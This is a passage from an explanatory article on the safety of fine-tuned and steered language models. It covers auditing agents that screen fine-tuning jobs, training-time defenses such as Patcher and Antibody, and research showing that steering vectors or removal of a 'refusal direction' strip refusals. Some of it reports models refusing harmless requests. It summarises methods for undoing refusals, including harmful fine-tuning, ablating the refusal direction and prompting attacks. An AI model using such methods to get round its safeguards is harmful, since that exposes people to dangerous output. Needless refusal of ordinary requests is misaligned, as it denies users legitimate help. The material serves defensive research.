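The headline rates are uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate from well under 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, and those 100 audits covered only five models. The cutoff of 9 also comes from the same audits that produced the rates. A cutoff strict enough to avoid the single false alarm reduced detection with all tools from 56.2 to 6.2 percent.

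The result in the last row of the table looks more stable. Ten agents each audited the job, and another agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. By examining only the data and questioning the two models, this arrangement caught 49.4 percent of harmful models without a false alarm, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent with the same tools. It costs more than ten times as much to run.

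Detection also varied between attacks. The auditor caught each of the eight at least some of the time, but 56.2 percent is an average, and a well-informed attacker would pick a method it seldom catches. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, and they do not consider the agent ready for deployment. A newer model than Claude Sonnet 4 might well do better, since the choice of model affected detection in their comparison. With only the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 percent at the 1 percent false-alarm rate, while Claude caught 20.3 percent.

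### What those rates would mean for 10,000 jobs

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are harmful. Both numbers are invented, since providers do not publish the real ones. With the auditor's best rates at 1 percent false alarms,

harmful jobs caught = 0.562 × 10 = 5.6

honest jobs flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

share of flagged jobs that are harmful = 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) = 5.3 percent

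The provider would catch five or six of the ten harmful jobs. It would also flag about 100 honest customers, or some 18 for every harmful job it caught. The auditor correctly clears 99 percent of honest jobs, but honest jobs outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a 1 percent error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If the true false-alarm rate were 5 percent, the provider would flag about 500 honest customers.

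Blocking every flagged job automatically would therefore be a poor idea. But 106 flagged jobs are far easier to review by hand than 10,000, so the auditor could still be useful for choosing which jobs people review. Running a second audit on each flagged job would remove some false alarms, though probably fewer than if the two audits' errors were independent, because an auditor that mistakes protein data for bad medical advice once may do so again.

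A basic audit costs little compared with fine-tuning. In the study, it took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Auditing all 10,000 jobs would cost about $10,000, compared with $1.2 million for the training. But the $1 audit used only the training data and questions to the two models, and at a 1 percent false-alarm rate it would catch just two of the ten harmful jobs. The version that catches five or six costs more because it runs longer and uses more tools.

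### Honest customers and their data

Developers have complained about OpenAI's safety checks on fine-tuned models. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one developer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to turn questions about data into analysis plans had failed the checks. The developer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same dataset, random seed and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem and that new jobs should work, which suggests that the check was at fault.

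Another developer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe although it followed the rules, and complained that the company had not explained what triggers a block. A second user objected to spending time and money on a dataset only to have it blocked a month later.

These are customers' own accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is. When a model fine-tuned on harmless data fails a test, the test may have found real damage, because harmless data can weaken refusals. The developer would want to know about that before releasing the model to the public. To distinguish real damage from a false alarm, the developer needs more detail than the name of the failed category.

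Screening also reduces privacy. Companies fine-tune models on contracts, medical notes and customer conversations, and a provider must process this material to screen it. Microsoft limits the exposure by testing models in private workspaces reserved for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service. It keeps no training data from the tests, only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

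An auditing agent would be more intrusive. It reads individual examples and quotes them to justify its score, and anyone who reviews a flagged job would have to read them too. In the example above, reviewers would look through the files of about 100 customers who had done nothing wrong. If a provider deletes everything except the verdict, as Microsoft does, it protects those customers but has little evidence to consult when one of them disputes the result.

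### OpenAI's tests for severe risks

OpenAI tests its own models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These tests are separate from the 13-category check on customers' models. Fine-tuning is relevant to these tests because a model trained for a dangerous task may be better at it than the version on sale.

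OpenAI once committed to testing specially trained versions of its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised that commitment in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* and called on other companies to match it, but he found little public evidence that OpenAI was keeping it.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Adler objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

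Under the revised policy, OpenAI still reassesses a model if a significant change, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, makes the earlier assessment outdated. It tests a version that rarely refuses, and when it plans to release the weights, testers should take steps such as fine-tuning the model. But if a model has stayed below the "High" threshold for dangerous abilities, fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. OpenAI therefore decides case by case whether to test a fine-tuned version, whereas Adler wanted a standing commitment.

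OpenAI answered its critics indirectly. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a reporter asked about its policies after it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson pointed to the framework's focus on severe harms and on deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, and cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI had said it would prioritize testing models more powerful than anything else in the industry. This reasonably explains where OpenAI spends its effort, but it doesn't address Adler's main complaint. He wrote on X that people could disagree about whether such tests were needed, but that he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about having dropped the commitment.

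OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to find out whether the model could reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days.

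## Can a model be trained so that its safety survives fine-tuning?

A provider that screens fine-tuning jobs will miss some harmful ones, and nobody screens the jobs people run on downloaded weights. Researchers have therefore tried to make safety training harder to undo. Their defenses act before, during or after the customer's training. Only those that act before it can protect an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the weights decides how to train them and whether to repair the model's safety afterwards.

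### Training against a simulated attack

Most of the defenses that act beforehand share one idea. During safety training, the developer plays the attacker, works out what a step of harmful fine-tuning would do to the model, and adjusts the original so that it would stay safe after that step. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

L_safe(θ − η∇L_harm(θ)) + λL_useful(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. Each L is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives higher probability to the responses in some dataset. L_harm is the loss on harmful answers to harmful requests, L_safe is the loss on refusals of such requests, and L_useful is the loss on ordinary tasks. The gradient ∇L_harm(θ) lists how fast L_harm would rise as each weight increases, so subtracting it, scaled by the step size η, makes harmful answers more likely. The expression in the first brackets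 therefore gives the model's weights after one step of harmful fine-tuning. λ sets how much usefulness counts relative to safety.

The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on a batch of harmful examples and measures how readily the damaged copy still refuses harmful requests. The developer then changes the original model in the direction that would make the damaged copy refuse more, adds a correction to keep the original useful, and discards the copy. The developer repeats this many times with fresh examples.

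A model that withstands the simulated attack may still fail against a real one. Suppose a score measures how strongly a model prefers to refuse, and the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. Each step of harmful training lowers the score by 1. A developer who simulates one step might raise the score to 1.5, so the copy still refuses at 0.5. An attacker who takes two steps lowers it to −0.5, and the model stops refusing. A real attack may also use different harmful data or another training method, which can change the weights in ways the developer never tried.

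### Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and TAR

Vaccine, a method from 2024, simulates damage to the activations instead of the weights. It finds the small shift in activations that would hurt a refusal most and trains the model to refuse despite it. The shift is

δ = ρ × g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to the activations, ‖g‖ is its length and ρ sets the size of the shift.

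During safety training, Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning on the model's weights and measures how far L_harm, the loss on harmful data, falls. A large fall means an attacker would make quick progress, so Booster penalizes it.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine and Booster in a method called VaccineBooster and tested it on Llama-2-7B. After a harmful fine-tuning attack, the combination had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation filter, while Booster alone had the highest refusal rate, 50 percent. They ran each setting once on ten prompts, so 50 percent means five refusals. They describe the trade-off only as a pattern they observed.

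Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove harmful information from the model. It trains the model until its activations for harmful questions and answers resemble random noise in every layer, which should leave little for later fine-tuning to recover. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes its method, TAR, as the first to hold up under the attacks considered in the paper. TAR starts by scrambling activations in a similar way to RepNoise, then trains the model against simulated attacks that run for many steps.

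### Longer simulated attacks

Simulating a long attack before every update is expensive. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, proposed reusing each one. Their method, Patcher, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference δ, the "attack vector", records how far the attack moved each weight. For the next 1,000 updates, the developer minimizes

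α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

With α set to 0.5, the model has to respond safely equally well with and without the attack vector. Patcher then simulates a new attack and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in total. This takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long if the attack and defense run in parallel on separate processors.

The researchers also worked out why length matters. The developer wants each update to point in the direction that best protects against the real attack, but can only estimate that direction from the simulated one. For small step sizes, the relative error in the estimate is at most about

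η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

T_train is the number of simulated steps and T_test the number in the real attack. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, which disappears when T_train equals T_test. The first term remains even then and grows with the length of the attack, because the method does not account for how a change in the starting weights would alter the attack's path. The bound also assumes that the attacker uses the developer's own harmful dataset and step size.

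The test attack fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and math problems, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model answered, and averaged it over three lists of requests. Compared with ordinary safety training, Patcher lowered this rate from 51 to 21 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 54 to 28 percent on Qwen3-4B and from 77 to 46 percent on Llama-3-8B, the largest of the three models.

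How much Patcher helps depends heavily on who grades the answers. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max. The researchers had four other models grade the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment as well:

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | Patcher | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% | 22% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% | 27% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% | 24% |
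| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% | 26% |

Patcher does better with every judge, but with the other four its lead is only three to six points, not much more than the variation between runs. A student labeled 650 responses by hand and marked 137 as harmful, while Qwen3-Max labeled 139 as harmful, which gives some support to the larger estimate. But there was only one human labeler, and their labels often differed from Qwen3-Max's on which responses were harmful.

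Patcher was also less effective when the attack changed. When the harmful examples came from a different source, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 71 percent of one list of requests with Patcher, compared with 76 percent after ordinary safety training. One change in the training settings raised the average attack success rate to 64 percent. The paper reports these failures and suggests simulating more kinds of attack.

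The Patcher model showed little sign of being less useful. After fine-tuning on a mixture of Alpaca and harmful examples, it scored 41.9 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 35.7 percent for the ordinary model. The researchers worry that a model hardened against changes to its weights may learn less from a LoRA adapter. In one test using an adapter, the Patcher model scored only 16.6 percent on math problems, but the ordinary model scored 16.0 percent, so the hardening may not explain the low score.

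### Defenses during the customer's training

A provider that runs the training itself can intervene while the model trains on the customer's data. Lisa, another method from 2024, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and penalizes large changes to the weights. Other methods restrict the update directly. For example, Qi and colleagues proposed a constraint on the first few tokens of a response in their work on shallow alignment.

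Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combined a defense before training with one during it. The first part resembles Booster and moves the model to a region where a small harmful step barely lowers L_harm. The second part decides how much the model should learn from each of the customer's examples. For every example it computes

r = log [p(customer's answer) / p(standard refusal)]

where p is the probability the model gives to each response. It then turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1:

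weight of example i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ exp(r_j / τ)

The sum runs over all examples in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. If τ is 1 and a batch has two examples, with scores of 2 and −2, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. A safety-trained model is more likely to refuse a harmful request than answer it, so harmful examples get low scores and the model learns little from them.

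Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on customer datasets in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. They then gave the model 699 harmful prompts. The harmful score in the table is the percentage of its responses that an automated moderator flagged. The other columns give the model's score on the customer's task.

| Method | News topics: harmful | News topics: task | Math: harmful | Math: task | General instructions: harmful | General instructions: task |
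|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.6 | 85.4 | 23.9 | 10.9 | 39.5 | 61.4 |
| Vaccine | 39.7 | 82.4 | 23.6 | 11.7 | 55.9 | 54.3 |
| Lisa | 20.9 | 84.5 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 57.6 |
| Booster | 15.9 | 86.7 | 9.1 | 16.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.2 | 87.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 | 24.2 | 58.1 |

Antibody nearly eliminated flagged responses after fine-tuning on news and math, with little or no loss in task performance. Its harmful score after training on math was below 1 percent on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It did much worse on general instructions, where Lisa outperformed it. That test was run only once and used five times as many passes through the data, so the kind of data may not fully explain the difference. Still, general instructions were also the harmless data that most often weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' 138 models, and many customers train on similar data.

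The weighting probably has a side effect that these tests don't measure. It depends on whether the model is more likely to refuse than comply, which is an imperfect sign of whether an example is harmful. If a pharmacy trained its chatbot to discuss maximum doses, its examples would get low scores, and Antibody would probably slow the learning the pharmacy is paying for.

### Repair after training

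The provider can also repair the model after fine-tuning. Antidote identifies the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers and removes them.

In January 2026, Zhang, He and colleagues reported in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example can be enough to restore a fine-tuned model's safety. They collected 256 harmful requests, had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat generate a refusal for each, and searched for the pair that best restored safety without disturbing the customer's task. The selected pair was a general question about getting around security checks and a short refusal. They then trained the damaged model on that pair for ten passes.

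Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5 to 95.5 percent, and the repair lowered it to zero. The rate for Mistral-7B rose from 23.6 to 98.5 percent and fell to 16.4 after the repair, while the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 12.1 to 98.8 percent and fell to 10.0. The repair worked even when the harmful data contained a bad answer to the same question the repair used. To repair GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues had to use ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. Fine-tuning on database queries left GPT-4.1 with an attack success rate of 12.4 percent, which the repair also reduced to zero.

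Ordinary training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, again on database queries, left an attack success rate of 15.4 percent. Among older defenses, Vaccine lowered the rate only to 14.6 percent, Lisa to 12.0 and Antidote to 10.8. Lisa and Antidote also lowered the model's score on the customer's task by five to seven points. The one-example repair took a minute or two and lowered the attack success rate to zero without reducing the task score.

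Vaccine also did poorly in the Antibody and Patcher experiments, often worse than ordinary training. All three comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have less reason to tune Vaccine well, though the Patcher researchers tried it at eight strengths and used the best one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the structure of the safety gradient, the change in the weights computed from a refusal example. In each layer this change is a large matrix, but most of it lies along a few directions. In the four open-weight models they examined, the top 20 directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient's squared size. Different refusal examples also pushed the weights in similar directions, so one good example can replace many. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models can still detect harmful requests. If they can, the repair only has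 to reconnect that detection to a refusal.

The repaired models refused slightly more harmful requests than the originals had before any damage, and they may also refuse more harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with the customer's task, a general knowledge test and a conversation test, none of which is designed to detect that. The repair's success also depends on the example used. A refusal about malware left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate of 16.4 percent, while two general refusals brought it to zero. The provider must also repeat the repair after every round of training, so the method can't protect a model whose weights are public.

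### How small changes in a test undid earlier claims

RepNoise and TAR were designed to protect models whose weights are public, and the evidence for them looked strong in 2024. The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper tested 28 variants of attack and claimed that its method resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

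Qi, Wei and colleagues checked both claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first posted in December 2024). For RepNoise, they used the original researchers' published model, code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, and they ran the attack five times. The published result fell within the range they found. But at two of the original learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had undergone the same attack without RepNoise. Repeating the original attacks on TAR with different random seeds also broke it.

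An attacker needs only one success, so the average result across runs understates the risk. An attack that works one time in five has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

Results also shifted drastically when Qi and colleagues made other small changes: using different software for the same attack, altering the fine-tuning settings, or changing the template that wraps each test question. They also found that the original tests could miss important side effects of the defenses, and that methods that supposedly make a model "unlearn" information often leave that information easy to recover.

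They do not conclude that the defenses are worthless, since a safeguard that fails in the worst case may still make an attack harder. They recommend claiming less and stating exactly what was tested, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not cover longer attacks.

Of the later papers, the one on Patcher comes fairly close to this standard. It repeats its main attacks with five seeds, varies the data, the training method and the settings, and reports where the defense fails. But it gives average results, and a defender of public weights would want to know the worst run. The Antibody experiments use three seeds for most tests and a range of settings. They address an easier problem, because the provider controls the training and an attacker can only choose the data. Zhang and colleagues tried many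 kinds of harmful data, but their main results are single figures with no spread across seeds. VaccineBooster, which uses ten prompts, does not meet the standard, and Akram and colleagues do not claim that it does.

An open-weight model's safety must also survive attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and another safeguard against harmful fine-tuning failed against such attacks too. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that tests of tamper resistance should routinely include them.

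### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

These defenses mostly try to suppress something the model has already learned. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the main training data, which leaves less for an attacker to bring back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained some models on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

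The full filter has two stages. A program first passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which clears more than 90 percent of the collection with very little computation. A small language model trained on examples labeled by experts then classifies the rest to determine which documents to remove. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document the blocklist flags, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

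O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can get 46 percent of them right by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

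The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps, with two runs of full fine-tuning and two of LoRA. The models were substantially resistant throughout, whereas the researchers report that earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful material and was among the best earlier defenses.

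That is the strongest result against fine-tuning described here, but running 10,000 steps takes little time or money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at around $200. An attacker with a larger budget could train for longer than the researchers did. The post also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the resistance of different safeguards changes as models grow.

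Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the passage, none of the defenses worked, alone or in combination.

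This matters less if a search engine can find the passage, because the user could have read it without the model's help. For a hosted model, the gap might even be useful, because a provider could give only vetted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers.

Filtering works best when the harm depends on specialized facts that a developer can find and remove. A model can learn to write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email from ordinary writing, and filtering that out would ruin the model for everything else. For requests like those, an open-weight model still depends on refusals. A developer also cannot apply filtering to a finished model without repeating its main training.

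## What does activation steering do to refusals?

Experiments published since 2025 show that activation steering, like fine-tuning, can weaken a model's refusals, even when the steering vector was made for something unrelated to safety. Developers have often treated steering as safer and more precise than fine-tuning because they can choose what to strengthen and set the amount with a single number.

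To make a steering vector for a trait such as formality, the developer collects pairs of texts that differ only in that trait. The developer runs the model on both texts in each pair, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences:

v = average of [h(text with the trait) − h(text without it)]

Whatever the two texts share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. When someone later uses the model, software replaces each activation h at that layer with

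h' = h + mv

The multiplier m sets the strength. A negative m pushes the model away from the trait.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They repeated this at many places in the model and kept the difference vector that controlled refusals best while changing little else. This vector gives the model's refusal direction, written r̂ when scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation h onto it, r̂ · h, measures how far h points in that direction.

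Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the projection from the activations led models that had refused nearly every harmful request to begin answering. On a list of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate reached 78 to 84 percent in three Qwen models. In three Llama 2 models, it was 4 to 23 percent with the default system prompt, which contains safety rules, and 61 to 80 percent without that prompt. An edit to the weights can make the removal permanent, and people have since shared open-weight models altered in this way.

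Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports groups of directions in which every direction, and every positive mixture of them, controls refusal. It found groups with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining because a request is dangerous, because the model lacks the ability, or because the question leaves out necessary information. The directions differed, with the safety-related ones closer to one another than to the rest, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

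A model may also represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens just after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Cao and colleagues found a similar separation when they probed models after fine-tuning.

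### How an unrelated vector can weaken refusals

A toy example with invented numbers shows how steering for tone could affect safety. Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 6 on the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the projection is above 4. A developer adds a vector v to make replies warmer, with m set to 1. The vector has length 10, and its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.3. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) The new projection is

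6 + 10 × (−0.3) = 3

The model now answers. The developer can try to repair the vector by subtracting the part that lies along the refusal direction:

v_repaired = v − (r̂ · v)r̂

This part has length 3 and points away from refusal, so subtracting it returns the request's projection to 6, and the model refuses again. The repaired vector has length √(10² − 3²) ≈ 9.5, about 95 percent of the original length.

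The same overlap could also cause false refusals. With m set to −1, the original vector would make replies colder and raise every projection by 3. If a harmless request had a projection of 2, the projection would rise to 5 and the model would refuse the request.

### The 2026 audit

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested whether real steering vectors behave like this. They used six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights: one Llama 2 model, one Gemma model and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They made vectors for nine traits not explicitly tied to refusal, including flattery, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They built each vector from multiple-choice questions. The model read each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that expressed the trait and once by the letter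 of the opposite answer.

They then steered the models in both directions and gave them 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They sent each request on its own and also combined it with two simple, published prompting attacks. One dictates the first sentence of the answer, and the other forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

With plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When combined with the attacks, some steering vectors raised it by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Steering can therefore have little effect in a test with plain requests and still make the model much easier to attack.

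A trait's name was a poor guide to how steering toward it affected refusals. Steering toward flattery or openness generally made the models answer harmful requests more often, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them do so less often. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. Li and colleagues measured how quickly the attack success rate rose as they increased m, and compared this with each vector's cosine. With the attack that dictated the first sentence, the cosine explained at least 85 percent of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen 3B. With plain requests and with the other attack, it explained 61 to 98 percent in all six. Each percentage comes from only nine vectors and a single run, so the exact values are uncertain,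 but the relationship was strong in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test.

Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A self-awareness vector that pointed away from refusal reduced these false refusals, while a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed toward refusal, increased them sharply. The second vector's lower attack success rate therefore came partly from a general tendency to refuse. Scores on two general knowledge tests usually moved by less than five points, so a loss of ability does not explain the results, although Llama 2 lost as much as 8.5 points on one test.

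### How well the repair works

Li and colleagues also tried the repair from the toy example, subtracting the refusal component from each vector, but it worked far less well than in the example. Averaged over the three tests, the typical change in attack success rate shrank by 11 percent in Qwen 3B and by 15 to 25 percent in the other models. For Qwen 14B under the attack that dictates the first sentence, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

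These averages include both rises and falls, so the repair also removed some of the protection that certain vectors provided. A developer would want to apply it only to vectors that point away from refusal. The audit does not measure whether the repaired vectors still produced their traits. A vector that keeps 95 percent of its length may lose more than 5 percent of its effect if the removed part mattered more than the rest.

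The researchers suggest two reasons for the weak result. Refusal has several dimensions, so a vector can be perpendicular to the main refusal direction and still overlap with others. The layers after the steering can also turn the remaining vector into something that affects refusal again. Neither can happen in the toy example, which has only one refusal direction and no later layers.

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci reported a better repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They had a program learn which direction to remove from each steering vector, instead of assuming it was the refusal direction. The program favors directions whose removal makes typical refusal words more likely when the model responds to harmful requests. The removal must also keep the steered output close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the trait, without making the model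 more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The tests used steering vectors for three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows the attack success rate in seven test conditions, three of which used types of attack that were not in the training data.

| | Qwen 7B: mean | Qwen 7B: worst | Qwen 14B: mean | Qwen 14B: worst | Llama 8B: mean | Llama 8B: worst |
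|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction left Llama's worst result unchanged, at about 51 percent, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 8.3 percent. Li and Kasneci report that the steering kept its intended effect and that false refusals barely changed.

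The Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. This is probably because the new vectors push somewhat toward refusal, since the program gets credit for raising refusal above the original level as well as for restoring it. Developers may welcome this, but it weakens the evidence that the method found the exact part of the vector that did the damage. The tests also covered only the three traits that were easiest to steer.

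### Steering for obedience and for tidy output

The traits in the audit come from research on AI behavior, and few companies would want a more power-seeking chatbot. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two goals that a company might well have. One was to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, and the other was to make it produce JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read.

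They made the first vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the beginning of a refusal and the beginning of a helpful answer. They made the second by comparing the model's activations on ordinary requests with its activations on the same requests plus an instruction to use JSON. The first vector reduced Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 percent, and the second raised its share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 percent.

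The vectors also weakened the models' safety. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, the obedience vector raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0 to 11.5 percent. The obedience result is not very surprising, because a vector that separates helpful openings from refusals is close to a reversed refusal direction. The JSON result is more worrying, because few people would expect an output format to affect safety.

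Xiong and colleagues assumed that the company controls the steering and that an attacker can only send prompts. Without steering, one automated attack, which rewrites a request until the model answers, succeeded 77 percent of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate rose to 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the obedience vector. Two other attacks also became more effective, though the researchers tested those on only 50 requests.

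The researchers trace the damage mainly to the first few tokens of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect and where the steered and original models' probabilities differed most. A model steered toward JSON tends to open with the beginning of a data structure instead of "I cannot", and then continues from there. Steering also moved about 60 percent of harmful requests across a line separating them from harmless ones in a two-dimensional map of the activations, but this is weaker evidence because such maps distort distances between points.

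A vector made from both harmless and harmful examples did less damage in a preliminary test. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat every steering vector as a change to the model and repeat the safety tests, including automated attacks, whenever they change the vector, its strength or the layers where it applies.

### Random vectors and harmless features

Overlap with the refusal direction does not fully explain the damage, so a developer who computes each vector's cosine with that direction and rejects those that point the wrong way would still miss some harmful vectors. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several families of open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, in completely random directions. Without steering, the models answered none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. With random steering, they answered between 1 and 13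 percent, depending on the model and the request.

A random vector has almost no overlap with any particular direction. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size. For a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, that is

1/√4,096 = 1/64 = 0.016

In the toy example, a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.016 would lower the projection from 6 to 5.84, far too little to stop a refusal.

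Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. Each feature has a readable label, so a developer can choose one by its apparent meaning. The steered model answered 4.6 percent of harmful requests on average, the same as with random vectors. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made it answer at least one of the 100 requests. The most damaging features had labels related to grammar, lists and branding. A feature for Portuguese, for example, made the model write in Portuguese as intended but also answer a request it had refused before.

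The 30 most damaging of these features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction, which is practically zero, so they did not point away from refusal. The researchers conclude that steering disturbs the later computation that produces a refusal, in a way that a simple comparison of directions cannot reveal.

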